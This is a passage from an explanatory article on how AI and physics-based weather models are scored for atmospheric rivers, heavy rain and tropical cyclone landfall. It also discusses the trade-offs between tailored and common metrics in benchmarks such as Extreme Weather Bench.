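The AI models had a better CSI than HRES in almost all of McGovern's comparisons. In North America, they also placed the river's centre more accurately and more often predicted its final area at longer lead times. In Europe and Australia, they placed the centre less accurately than HRES. McGovern and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the small number of rivers there.

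A model can do well on overlap and badly on displacement because displacement depends on the centre of the whole area over land. If a forecast river hits the right stretch of coast but reaches too far inland, the forecast still covers most of the real area, but its centre moves inland. In that case, overlap would be the better guide for a flood forecaster on the coast.

In one North American case, every model predicted an atmospheric river ten days ahead, but they disagreed widely on its position, shape and strength. Three days ahead, the forecasts were much closer to the actual river. AIFS was the closest of the AI models, but it missed an area of intense moisture transport over British Columbia that HRES predicted.

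These results may flatter the AI models, because they trained on ERA5, the reference here, and EWB has no marginal events for this hazard.

### Low errors and misplaced rivers

Scoring every day of a season gives a less favourable picture of AI models. In *Physics-Based Versus AI Weather Prediction Models*, Davis, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with five AI models in 152 daily forecasts for the US West Coast, from November 2023 to March 2024. The AI models often had lower RMSE on individual variables, but HRES was better at detecting atmospheric rivers for the first four days. After that, Pangu-Weather matched HRES and the other AI models were slightly behind. Microsoft's Aurora had some of the lowest errors on individual variables but was consistently the worst at detecting rivers.

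The team described its method in an early presentation, *Do AI models produce better atmospheric river forecasts than physics-based models?* (2025). A neural network outlined the rivers in each forecast and in ERA5, and a forecast counted as a hit if its river's centre lay within 1,000 km of the centre of one in ERA5. This limit is generous, since San Francisco and Portland are only 860 km apart, but the results were similar with a limit of 500 km. GraphCast and Aurora had the lowest errors, though GraphCast's rivers came ashore too far south from about the fourth day of the forecast.

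Smoothing weakens the narrow core that defines an atmospheric river, which could explain how a model can have low errors and still fail to reproduce the river. Davis's team lists smoothing as one possible cause, along with the AI models' coarser grids and too few examples of such rivers in their training data.

The choice of detection program also affects the result. Lopez-Marti and colleagues scored a year of forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES with three programs. The AI models matched or slightly beat HRES on the RMSE of vapour transport, but they reproduced its highest values less well. No model scored best on detection with all three programs. HRES did relatively better with the program with the strictest requirements for a river's shape, especially outside the tropics and at short lead times. As lead time increased, that program found too many rivers in all the models'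 forecasts, while the other two found too few. A benchmark that uses only one detection program, such as EWB, can't show whether its ranking depends on the program.

All these tests use ERA5 as the truth, but aircraft provide an independent check. Research flights over the Pacific drop instruments that measure humidity and wind as they fall, and scientists can calculate the moisture transport directly from these measurements. Rouzegari and colleagues used about 2,360 of these profiles to test a regional AI model with a 2 km grid over the western United States. It had lower errors than its competitors, and its detection improved at the most extreme threshold, 750 kg per metre per second. The profiles cover only places where aircraft flew, so they can only supplement ERA5.

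### From vapour to rain

Rainfall is more directly linked to flooding than the atmospheric river that brings it. In *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events*, Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) used EWB's detection rules to find 3,564 atmospheric rivers between April 2021 and December 2024. Several of them also built EWB. They scored 24-hour rain forecasts up to ten days ahead against the satellite product IMERG, within the area of each river and 250 km around it. They compared GraphCast and AIFS with NOAA's main physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), and the average of its ensemble, GEFS.

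For heavy rain, they used the fractions skill score, which gives credit for near misses. NOAA's *GFS Precipitation Scores (12Z cycles; 2002–2024)* uses the same score to track GFS from year to year. The tester marks every grid cell where the rain exceeds a threshold, in this case the local 95th percentile of 24-hour totals. Around each cell $i$, the tester then calculates the share of marked cells in a surrounding square, $f_i$ for the forecast and $o_i$ for the observations:

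$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_i o_i^2}$$

The score is 1 when the shares match everywhere and 0 when the forecast and observed squares with heavy rain never overlap.

In the ten-cell example at the start, the forecast that placed the storm one cell away from the real one had the worst RMSE of the three. With a threshold of 15 mm, its fractions skill score is 0 for a neighbourhood of one cell, 0.67 for three cells and 0.80 for five. The dry and smeared forecasts score 0 at every size because neither reaches 15 mm, so the displaced storm ranks first with three or five cells.

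Vicens-Miquel and colleagues used squares of 15 by 15 cells. At 40° latitude, each square measures about 420 km from north to south and 320 km from east to west, an area the size of Greece. The table gives their global results.

| Measure | GraphCast and AIFS | GFS and GEFS average |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions skill score for heavy rain, day 1 | about 0.61 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Correlation with observed rain, day 1 | above 0.70 | below about 0.13 |
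| Correlation with observed rain, day 10 | 0.27–0.29 | below about 0.13 |
| Average error in rainfall | Too wet | Too dry |
| Average error where heavy rain fell | Too wet at first, too dry by day 10 | Too dry throughout |

When the team scored North America, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand separately, the AI models also predicted position best in each region. The models differed much less in predicting whether it would rain at all.

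The AI models were less accurate on amounts. One day ahead, they predicted moderate to heavy totals too often, while GFS and GEFS had nearly the right frequency for most totals up to 20 mm. Where heavy rain fell, the AI models were on average too wet at shorter lead times and too dry at longer ones, so their average error was close to zero around days seven and eight. A dam operator who looked only at that average might trust the forecasts for those days most, even though individual errors were still large.

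A model that forecasts one step from water vapour to flood well won't necessarily forecast the next one well. Aurora predicted individual weather variables well but detected atmospheric rivers poorly. GraphCast and AIFS predicted the location of heavy rain well but got the amounts wrong. Flooding also depends on other factors, such as how wet the soil is and whether the water falls as rain or snow. Even if the forecast total is perfect, a temperature error of 2 °C can make the forecast wrong about rain or snow over a large area of mountains.

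The amounts also depend on how the team prepared the observations. IMERG has a finer grid than the models, and the team kept the highest IMERG value within each model cell to avoid averaging away local extremes. If four points in a cell received 10, 20, 30 and 60 mm, a model that correctly predicted the cell's average of 30 mm would be scored as 30 mm too dry. Some of the dry error in GFS and GEFS is therefore an artefact, and the AI models' wet error would be larger against cell averages.

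Satellite estimates are also uncertain in heavy rain and over mountains, where atmospheric rivers do much of their damage. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of Africa, scores forecasts separately against three rainfall products and treats differences between the products as a sign of uncertainty. The same check would be useful for atmospheric rivers. It will matter more as developers train models on satellite rain instead of ERA5 rain, as in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026), because a model trained on IMERG will have an advantage when IMERG is also the reference.

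### A suspiciously low score

The scores for GFS and GEFS are hard to believe. A correlation of 0.13 at a lead time of only one day means that the forecast accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the observed rain. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues give no specific explanation, but they say that the physics-based models tended to put rain further from its observed position in their example maps, particularly at longer lead times.

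Displacement would have to be very large to produce these scores. If a forecast has a small patch of heavy rain at the right size but in the wrong place, a fractions skill score of 0.23 with a 15-cell square implies a displacement of 11 or 12 cells, or more than 300 km from north to south. But in the North American example, all four models reproduced the broad orientation of the rain at short lead times. The GEFS average also scored about as badly as GFS, even though it is smoother, which should reduce the penalty for displaced rain.

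Other tests have found much better agreement. Baño-Medina and colleagues report far higher correlations for two other physics-based models in the western United States. Their figures aren't directly comparable, because they pooled all days and places, and the contrast between wet coasts and dry deserts raises the correlation. For GFS itself, Sridhar reports a day-one correlation above 0.3 in two Indian river basins, but the region and method were different.

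A mistake in matching the forecasts to the observations could produce this pattern, because pairing rain with the wrong time or place would barely change how often each amount occurs but would destroy the correlation. This is only a conjecture, but the code is public, so another group could test it by scoring GFS from a second archive or by adding HRES.

Adding HRES would also make the comparison fairer. GraphCast and AIFS started from ECMWF's analysis, while GFS and GEFS started from NOAA's, so some of the difference may come from the starting data. AIFS was also trained on data from the first 21 of the test's 45 months.

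The AI models may still be better than GFS. Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and Stewart (2025), in *A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models*, found that GraphCast had lower errors than GFS for rain over the United States, though it predicted intense rain less often. In their test, however, GFS's score improved more than GraphCast's as the neighbourhood grew, which makes GFS's low score with a 15-cell square more puzzling. Until someone explains the correlation, the gap between 0.61 and 0.23 is weak evidence of how much better the AI models are.

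### Rain in the neighbourhood

A neighbourhood can also turn a single forecast into probabilities. Loveday and Hertneky used this method to compare GraphCast with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), NOAA's physics-based regional model with a 3 km grid. They took 973 runs of each model from January 2022 to August 2024 and scored their forecasts of six-hour rain totals, up to 48 hours ahead, against gauges at US weather stations. The runs cover all kinds of rain, not only rain from atmospheric rivers.

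The method imitates a meteorologist who looks at the rain forecast around a town, not just the cell above it. It treats each grid cell around a station as an equally likely member of an ensemble and scores the ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). To focus on heavy rain, it uses the threshold-weighted CRPS, with the threshold at the local 99th percentile.

Suppose a gauge records 30 mm of rain. GraphCast predicts 10 mm in the cell that contains the gauge, an error of 20 mm. HRRR predicts no rain in the nearest cell, so its error is larger, at 30 mm. But if 21 of the 63 HRRR cells in the surrounding area predict 30 mm and the rest predict none, the neighbourhood forecast is a one-in-three chance of 30 mm. Its CRPS is (2/3)² × 30 = 13.3 mm, which is better than GraphCast's 20 mm.

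One GraphCast cell covers about the same area as a 7 by 9 block of HRRR cells, so Loveday and Hertneky paired neighbourhoods of similar physical size. The table shows which model scored better.

| Area used around each station | All rain amounts | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| One grid cell from each model | HRRR for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast at every lead time |
| About 21 × 27 km | HRRR at every lead time | HRRR at short lead times only |
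| About 63 × 81 km | HRRR at every lead time | HRRR at short lead times only |

The ranking changes because the models make different kinds of errors. HRRR produces small, intense areas of rain that are often slightly out of place, and a larger neighbourhood removes much of the penalty for that displacement. GraphCast's rain is already smooth, so looking at nearby cells adds less information. Its coarse grid only partly explains this smoothness. When Loveday and Hertneky averaged HRRR's rain over an area the size of a GraphCast cell, HRRR still predicted heavy rain much more often than GraphCast did.

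HRRR's advantage in heavy rain at short range may come from the radar data in its starting state. With a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only at six hours ahead and only with the largest neighbourhood. After the researchers corrected each model's usual errors in rain amounts, to imitate a forecaster who knows the model well, HRRR's advantage in heavy rain disappeared by about 24 hours ahead.

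Model rankings can also change from one large neighbourhood size to another. Baño-Medina and colleagues compared a regional AI model with a 6 km grid to West-WRF, a physics-based model, over three winters in the western United States. West-WRF had larger errors in individual grid cells. But for rain above 20 mm, it had the higher fractions skill score in neighbourhoods wider than about 280 km when forecasting two days ahead, and wider than about 160 km when forecasting four days ahead.

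A third model in that study, an AI model with a 31 km grid, generally had the lowest errors but underestimated daily totals above 20 mm. The 6 km AI model predicted heavy rain at nearly the right frequency up to the 99th percentile, although it began to predict too little above 150 mm. Ranking these models by RMSE would therefore favour the one that gives the least warning of extreme rain.

The size of the neighbourhood should depend on the decision the forecast informs. If a dam's catchment is 50 km across, a forecast that is skilful only over 300 km is of little use to the dam's operator, because the rain could just as easily fall in another river's catchment. A state emergency office deciding a few days ahead where to send pumps and rescue crews could use the same forecast, provided it can still move them when the location of the rain becomes clearer.

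## Tropical cyclones

Tropical cyclones, also called hurricanes or typhoons, cause harm through wind, rain and storm surge. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that they have caused more than 700,000 deaths and $1.4 trillion in losses over the past 50 years. Surge is a major reason to evacuate a coast, because several metres of water may destroy a house sturdy enough to survive the wind.

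People need time to evacuate, so the scores most relevant to evacuation are those for forecasts two to three days ahead. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects surge or tropical-storm-force winds (63 km/h) to arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). If those winds extend 200 km ahead of the centre of a storm moving at 20 km/h, they reach the coast ten hours before the centre does, so the watch depends on a forecast of a landfall 58 hours away.

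### Why landfall matters more than the average track

Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual centres of a storm at the same moment. A ten-day cyclone has about 40 six-hourly positions, and averaging the track error over them gives landfall no more weight than any position in mid-ocean.

The same track error can also have very different effects at the coast. Suppose a storm's path meets a straight coastline at an angle $\theta$. If the forecast path is parallel to the real one but a distance $e$ to one side, the landfall moves along the coast by

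$$d = \frac{e}{\sin\theta}$$

A 50 km error perpendicular to the storm's track shifts the forecast landfall by 50 km if the storm approaches at a right angle to the coast, but by 146 km if it approaches at 20° to the coast. An error along the track changes the forecast arrival time. If the forecast position is 100 km behind a storm moving at 20 km/h, the forecast landfall is five hours late.

A small error in a storm's forecast position can change who needs to leave. In the Northern Hemisphere, a storm heading straight for the coast blows water onshore to the right of its centre and offshore to the left. If the forecast puts the storm's centre on the wrong side of a bay, it can predict falling water where the surge will be highest. The storm's strength also affects how high the water rises and which buildings are safe to stay in.

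### How Extreme Weather Bench finds a landfall

Extreme Weather Bench (EWB) scores forecasts of 98 cyclones that made landfall. A model outputs weather maps, so a tracking program first has to find the storm in them. McGovern and colleagues' program looks for low-pressure centres around which the pressure rises by at least 2 hectopascals (hPa) within 5.5 degrees in every direction. It also requires a warm core, which distinguishes tropical cyclones from ordinary storms. It then links the centres into a track and takes the peak wind within 2 degrees, or about 220 km, of each centre.

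Landfall usually happens between two forecast positions, so the program draws a straight line between them and finds where the line crosses the coast. In this invented example, the coast runs east to west at 30.4°N.

| | Forecast at 06:00 | Interpolated landfall | Forecast at 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 30.0°N | 30.4°N | 31.2°N |
| Longitude | 87.0°W | 86.8°W | 86.4°W |
| Central pressure | 970 hPa | 975 hPa | 985 hPa |
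| Peak wind | 90 knots | 80 knots | 60 knots |

The forecast storm moves 1.2 degrees north in six hours and reaches the coast after 0.4 degrees, a third of the way. Landfall is therefore at 08:00, and the other values are also a third of the way between the two columns. If the real storm made landfall at 86.2°W at 03:00, with a pressure of 955 hPa and winds of 95 knots (176 km/h), the forecast landfall is 58 km too far west and five hours late. The forecast pressure is 20 hPa too high, and the forecast wind is 15 knots too weak.

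Hurricanes usually weaken after they reach land, so linear interpolation between a point at sea and one inland underestimates the wind at landfall. If the model's storm still had 90-knot winds at the coast, the interpolated value is 10 knots too low. EWB also interpolates the observed track at the same six-hour spacing, which should cancel much of this error.

EWB averages the absolute errors in distance, pressure and wind, but it keeps the sign of timing errors, so one landfall forecast 12 hours early and another 12 hours late average to zero. Averaging the absolute timing errors would show the size of these misses, and a separate count of late forecasts would show how often storms arrived earlier than predicted.

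### Forecasts that drop out of the score

McGovern's team uses several filters to avoid matching the wrong landfalls. The forecast landfall must be within 24 hours of the observed one, so that a storm's arrival in the Philippines isn't matched with its later arrival in Vietnam. The tracker searches only within 5 degrees, or about 560 km, of the observed track. It requires winds of at least 10 m/s at ten or more time steps, which could exclude a correct forecast of a storm that dies out quickly inland.

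These filters make sense for matching storms, but they can remove a model's worst forecasts. Suppose two models each forecast the same landfall five times.

| Forecast | Model A's landfall error | Model B's landfall error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 km | 60 km |
| 2 | 80 km | 80 km |
| 3 | 100 km | 100 km |
| 4 | 220 km | Dropped: landfall 30 hours late |
| 5 | 300 km | Dropped: storm stays at sea |
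| **Average of scored forecasts** | **152 km** | **80 km** |
| **Miss rate** | **0%** | **40%** |

Model B appears almost twice as accurate, although the models did equally well on the first three forecasts and B failed on the other two. Reporting the miss rate beside the average error would show B's two failures. A tester could also count the forecasts that put landfall within 300 km and 24 hours of the actual landfall, which gives A five out of five and B three out of five. EWB's four cyclone metrics include neither measure.

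Such misses occurred when Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours. EWB's time filter could discard forecasts that predict landfall this late, which would make the physics-based models look more accurate than they were.

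Other evaluations record missing forecasts. ExtremePhysBench (Wang and colleagues) marks missing output as invalid, so a model can't avoid a difficult case by producing no values. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports how often its tracker found the observed storm in each ensemble's members. For 53 storms in 2025, the tracker found the storm in 79% of members from FGN, the Google design behind WeatherNext 2, 78% from GenCast and 66% from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The tracker also missed the storm about 4% of the time in ECMWF's own analyses, so not every missing track is a forecast error.

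A low miss rate is not enough either. EWB has no marginal events for cyclones, so a model could achieve a low rate by forecasting landfall for every storm.

### EWB's results

McGovern and colleagues report results for each storm's first landfall. In the Western Hemisphere, the AI models mostly predicted central pressure better than HRES, though they did worse at longer lead times. In the Eastern Hemisphere, they all had larger errors in peak wind than HRES. Results for the place and time of landfall were mixed.

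A model can get a tropical cyclone's lowest pressure right and still make the storm too broad and its winds too weak, because the wind depends on how steeply the pressure rises away from the centre.

Performance can vary greatly between storms. In 2024, GraphCast's forecasts converged on Hurricane Beryl's eventual track fairly early, but all the AI models forecast Typhoon Yagi poorly at first. Yagi also shows a weakness in scoring only the first landfall, because its later landfalls matter more. It crossed the northern Philippines as a tropical storm, then became a violent typhoon before striking Hainan and northern Vietnam. EWB's software can score these later landfalls.

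### Why coarse grids weaken storms

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its eye. If the ring is 14 km wide and has 120-knot winds, a 28 km grid cell that is half in the ring and half in 70-knot winds averages only 95 knots. Training weakens the predicted winds further, because squared error favours smooth winds and the storms in ERA5 are already too weak.

In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that ECMWF's AIFS underestimated cyclone winds by almost 29 knots on average in 2025. They trained a second system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's errors from its forecast track and intensity and the atmosphere around the storm. On the 2025 storms, this correction reduced the average bias to about 2 knots and cut the average absolute error by two-thirds, to about 11 knots. For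 storms that strengthened very quickly, the error fell from around 70 knots to 23.

A model with a coarse grid can still forecast intensity well. WeatherNext Cyclones, the Google DeepMind model used in the 2025 hurricane season, also has a 28 km grid, but its developers trained it on records of nearly 5,000 storms as well as on global weather. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* lists the storm's peak wind and the reach of its damaging winds among the model's direct outputs. The model can therefore learn which peak wind goes with a given weather pattern without reproducing the storm's core on its grid. Google DeepMind says a version with a 111 km grid also performs well, and researchers don't yet fully understand why.

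This is a problem for EWB because its tracker reads peak winds from the weather map. Without a way to take in a model's direct wind forecast, or a correction like the one for AIFS, EWB would score a number that forecasters no longer need to use.

### Following storms in TCBench

*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole track instead of the landfall. It tests forecasts of an existing cyclone's position and strength over the next five days. It divides the position error into parts across and along the storm's path, which shift the place and time of landfall.

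On storms from 2023, a version of Google's cyclone model had the lowest track errors at most lead times, and GenCast was about as good as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Intensity was harder to predict, and at short lead times many models did worse than a forecast of no change in strength, though most did better from about three days ahead. Most models also had little or no skill in predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The clearest exceptions were Google's cyclone model and a version of Pangu-Weather with post-processed intensity forecasts.

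TCBench leaves missed storms out of its error averages but reports the share of forecasts it could compare with observations, which exceeded 50% only for AIFS. Gomez and colleagues think models often lose weaker storms, and they score each model only on the storms its forecasts contain. This can favour models that miss more storms, because weak storms are harder to forecast. The NHC's own track forecasts have smaller errors for storms that are already strong.

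### Official verification in 2025

The NHC avoids this advantage by comparing models only on forecasts that all of them made. The drawback is that if one model loses a storm, that case is excluded for every model. The NHC also scores the model output that forecasters could use at the time. A new run of a global model often finishes too late for the next official forecast, so the NHC takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength.

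The table shows average errors for the Atlantic in 2025. Google's entry is the average of its ensemble, and the baseline is a simple statistical forecast based on the storm's recent behaviour and past storms.

| Forecast | Track, 2 days | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 2 days | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 91 km | 151 km | **312 km** | 13.1 kt | **14.6 kt** | **20.4 kt** |
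| Google DeepMind | **77 km** | **123 km** | 321 km | **12.3 kt** | **14.6 kt** | 21.9 kt |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 121 km | 190 km | 323 km | 24.3 kt | 29.6 kt | 35.3 kt |
| NOAA's GFS, physics-based | 146 km | 238 km | 671 km | 20.2 kt | 25.8 kt | 32.2 kt |
| Statistical baseline | 354 km | 544 km | 794 km | 22.9 kt | 31.0 kt | 37.3 kt |

ECMWF's physics-based model was barely better than the skill baseline on wind three days ahead, and worse two days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the NHC found that the model had no intensity skill. EWB compares AI models with HRES, which comes from the same ECMWF system, so an AI model that beats HRES on landfall wind may still be of little use to a hurricane forecaster.

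In the eastern Pacific, Google's model beat the official track forecasts from two to five days ahead, but the official wind forecasts were better. These averages cover one season and exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because Google's forecasts weren't yet available. The five-day Atlantic figures are based on only 59 forecasts.

The NHC's report has no results for AIFS, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes a separate comparison for the same season. In that comparison, AIFS had lower track errors than the official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific but essentially no skill in forecasting intensity. An evacuation planner could have used its track forecasts but would have needed another source for intensity.

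The track error for a single landfall can differ greatly from the seasonal average. NOAA reports that four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the official track forecast was off by 20 km. The average error of official Atlantic forecasts at that lead time was 205 km.

### The 2026 season and forecasts that jump

Google's model has kept its lead in track forecasting in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) presents preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Google's five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the NHC's. Their intensity errors were about the same, and the best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted combination of models that corrects for their recent errors.

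Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the paper in which Google presented its cyclone model. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but checks by researchers who had no part in developing the model would be valuable. The NHC has not yet published its official report on the 2026 season.

Average error also leaves out how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. If a predicted landfall moves from Alabama to Louisiana and back within 18 hours, officials may evacuate the wrong people or wait too long to evacuate anyone. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast but at first shifted far more between runs. The NHC measures these changes at four and five days ahead, and accepts slightly larger errors in return for steadier forecasts. EWB could also measure how far each model's predicted landfall moves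 between runs.

### Scoring the town or the storm

Meteorologists can score a cyclone forecast at a fixed place, such as a town, or follow the storm wherever the forecast takes it. McGovern and colleagues say that EWB scores forecasts at fixed places because people care about the weather where they live. But its wind metric compares the peak wind at the forecast landfall with the peak wind at the actual landfall, even if the two are hundreds of kilometres apart, so it doesn't quite score a fixed place.

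A wind damage function shows the difference. One common form estimates the share of a building's value that a wind of speed $V$ destroys:

$$D(V) = \frac{x^3}{1+x^3}, \qquad x = \frac{\max(V - V_0,\ 0)}{V_h - V_0}$$

Damage begins at wind speed $V_0$ and reaches half the building's value at $V_h$. The right values depend on how people build, but suppose they are 50 and 150 knots, and a storm brings 120-knot winds to a town.

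| | Wind error when following the storm | Wind at the town | Loss at the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | – | 120 knots | 26% |
| Forecast with the right place but weak winds | 29 knots | 91 knots | 6% |
| Forecast with the right strength, 150 km away | 0 knots | 45 knots | 0% |

The displaced forecast gets a perfect wind score if the tester follows the storm, although it predicts no damage at the town. The other forecast has the right landfall, but its winds are too weak by the size of AIFS's average bias, which makes the predicted loss about 75% too low. EWB's distance metric would detect the displacement and its wind metric would detect the weak winds, but neither would show that both forecasts badly underestimate the damage. The damage function covers only wind, so it can't show whether people need to evacuate because of storm surge.

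Chalumeau and colleagues come closer to scoring damage by mapping the strongest wind at each place over the whole forecast. FGN's maps agreed best with ECMWF's analyses, followed by GenCast's, then those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. However, the team defined strong winds relative to each model's own range, so a model whose winds were all 20% too weak would not be penalized. Both AI models underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysis. A damage score would need a fixed threshold, such as hurricane force (64 knots), which might change the ranking.

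Verification that follows the storm is still useful to developers because it separates errors in steering from errors in structure. Wang and colleagues compare the wind and warmth around each storm's own centre, so they can judge the structure of a storm such as Meari even when the forecast misplaces it.

Evaluating an ensemble at a fixed place also avoids a problem with average tracks. In forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi's position several days ahead in 2025, the members of ECMWF's ensemble split into separate groups. An average track can run between such groups, where few members put the storm. At a fixed place, such as a town, the share of members with hurricane-force winds gives a probability that testers can check over many storms.

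## Tailored metrics or one metric for all events

Extreme Weather Bench (EWB) has about fourteen measures for its five types of event, in units that include degrees, kilometres, hours and knots, and no rule for combining them. It therefore doesn't show which model is best overall, which is what a weather service comparing models usually wants to know. Single rankings do exist for everyday weather. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, for example, ranks AI and physics-based models daily with standard metrics. A benchmark for extreme weather could also score every event in the same way, but it would lose much of the detail that makes tailored metrics useful.

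### What tailored metrics are good for

McGovern and colleagues argue that no single metric works for every hazard. Average temperature error is meaningful for a heat wave, but it has no equivalent for a hailstorm that the model's grid can't represent. Loveday and Hertneky reach the same conclusion by considering how people use forecasts. One meteorologist may use an ensemble to judge which type of thunderstorm is likely that afternoon. Another, working in an emergency centre, may study the shape of the tropopause, the upper boundary of the layer where most weather happens, to understand a storm well enough to answer urgent questions. Scoring the forecast at individual rain gauges wouldn't measure how well it serves either purpose.

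Tailored metrics also show what went wrong. If a model puts landfalls in the right place but makes the winds 30 knots too weak, its developers know what to fix, and forecasters know to get wind forecasts elsewhere. An overall score mixes position and wind errors together. Separating them is especially useful for AI models because their faults are less familiar. Brocker et al. (2026) write that AI forecasts look very promising on simple overall measures such as mean squared error, but that researchers are only beginning to understand where and when the forecasts are useful.

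Forecasters also already know many of these measures. A forecaster who has seen years of critical success index (CSI) scores for storm outlooks has some idea whether 0.4 is good, but nobody has the experience to judge a score on a new index.

### Forty-two chances to win

Each tailored metric depends on chosen settings, such as the minimum size of an atmospheric river or the largest timing error allowed for a landfall. Other reasonable choices could change how the models rank. Tailoring also leaves fewer cases for each metric, so a benchmark with 329 cases has only 14 for severe cold.

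With many metrics, some differences between models will be due to luck. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on fourteen measures at three lead times, making 42 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about two of the 42 will look significant by chance. If the comparisons are independent, each developer has a 65% chance of finding at least one significant result in their own model's favour. Real measures are correlated, which lowers this figure, but EWB also lets users divide the results by region, period and individual event, which gives developers many more results to choose from.

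The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 42 comparisons, the threshold falls to about 0.12%, which is hard to meet with few cases. If the test counts which model did better on each event, the correction raises the number of cold spells a model must win from 12 of 14 to all 14. For the 98 cyclones, a model must win 66, which a clearly better model could do.

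The choice of hazards can favor one model over another, just as the choice of metrics can. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a study of machine-learning benchmarks, shows that different subsets of the same tasks can produce different winners. A developer whose model does badly on cyclones could publish a benchmark that covers only heat, cold and rain, without altering any scores.

### Measures that several hazards can share

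EWB already uses some measures for more than one hazard. It reports lead time for heat, cold, thunderstorms and atmospheric rivers, area overlap for thunderstorms and atmospheric rivers, and displacement for atmospheric rivers and cyclones. These measures are easy to explain, and those in days or kilometres keep their physical meaning. But measures with the same name can be calculated differently. For thunderstorms, lead time is based on the earliest forecast that flags half of the observed area, while for heat the published formula compares start dates.

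Even an identical formula can give numbers that aren't comparable. If a forecast moves a straight band of width $w$ sideways by a distance $d$, its overlap score is

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

A 100 km position error gives a CSI of 0.43 for a thunderstorm area 250 km across, 0.67 for an atmospheric river 500 km wide, and 0.88 for a heat wave 1,500 km wide. A model that always misplaces events by 100 km would appear about twice as good at forecasting heat waves as thunderstorms.

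The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which counts only the dangerous part of the range, is a better candidate for a general metric. It remains a proper score, so exaggerating a forecast doesn't improve its expected score, and a tester can set the threshold separately for each place. Loveday and Hertneky used the local 99th percentile of rain so that they could average results across wet and dry parts of the United States. They also gave less weight to stations in crowded parts of the network so that those regions wouldn't dominate the average. Biegert and colleagues applied the same type of score to temperature, wind, pressure and rain, and expressed each result as an improvement over climatology. The models' ranking stayed largely the same as they raised the threshold.

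This score covers only values at individual points, so it can't assess the hour of landfall or the length of a heat wave. It also can't assess hail, which global models don't predict. A local percentile measures rarity, which is only loosely related to harm. Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) tested this connection in *TailWeather* by labelling unusual heat, cold, wind, rain and drought at every land point in ERA5 and comparing the labels with disasters from 1996 to 2023 in the EM-DAT database. For each hazard, they looked for the threshold that best balanced detecting the recorded disasters against flagging places and days without one.

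No single percentile threshold suits every hazard. For heat, cold and wind, the best threshold was much stricter than the dataset's standard one. For heavy rain it was below the 90th percentile, perhaps partly because flooding also depends on rain upstream and on how wet the soil is. Even above the 99th percentile, fewer than 1% of the hot places and days matched a recorded disaster. Gaps in the records may partly explain this, since EM-DAT has enough entries for a local comparison of all five hazards on only 4.7% of the world's land.

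Whether a metric measures rarity or harm can affect the choice of model. Liu and colleagues compared six forecast systems on extreme wind, and the systems ranked differently at detecting unusual wind than at capturing recorded wind disasters.

Money or lives lost would be a more meaningful common unit. A loss metric could compare a missed heat wave with a hurricane forecast in the wrong place, but it needs damage functions and population data for every hazard. Adding deaths to property damage also requires putting a price on a life. Relative economic value doesn't need loss data, but it describes one decision at a time, and combining several decisions into one score would still require weights.

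### How the baseline can choose the winner

Testers often combine errors in different units by converting each one to skill, the fraction by which the model reduces a baseline forecast's error. If the model's error is $e$ and the baseline's is $b$, the skill is $1 - e/b$. This removes the units, but which model scores best can then depend on the choice of baseline.

Suppose model A has an error of 1 °C in heat waves and 200 km at landfall, and model B has errors of 2 °C and 120 km. The baseline error at landfall is 200 km. For heat waves, the baseline error might be 2 °C if the tester uses an older weather model, or 4 °C with a cruder baseline such as the long-term average.

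| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Landfall skill | 0% | 40% |
| Heat skill, 2 °C baseline | 50% | 0% |
| **Mean skill, 2 °C baseline** | **25%** | 20% |
| Heat skill, 4 °C baseline | 75% | 50% |
| **Mean skill, 4 °C baseline** | 37.5% | **45%** |

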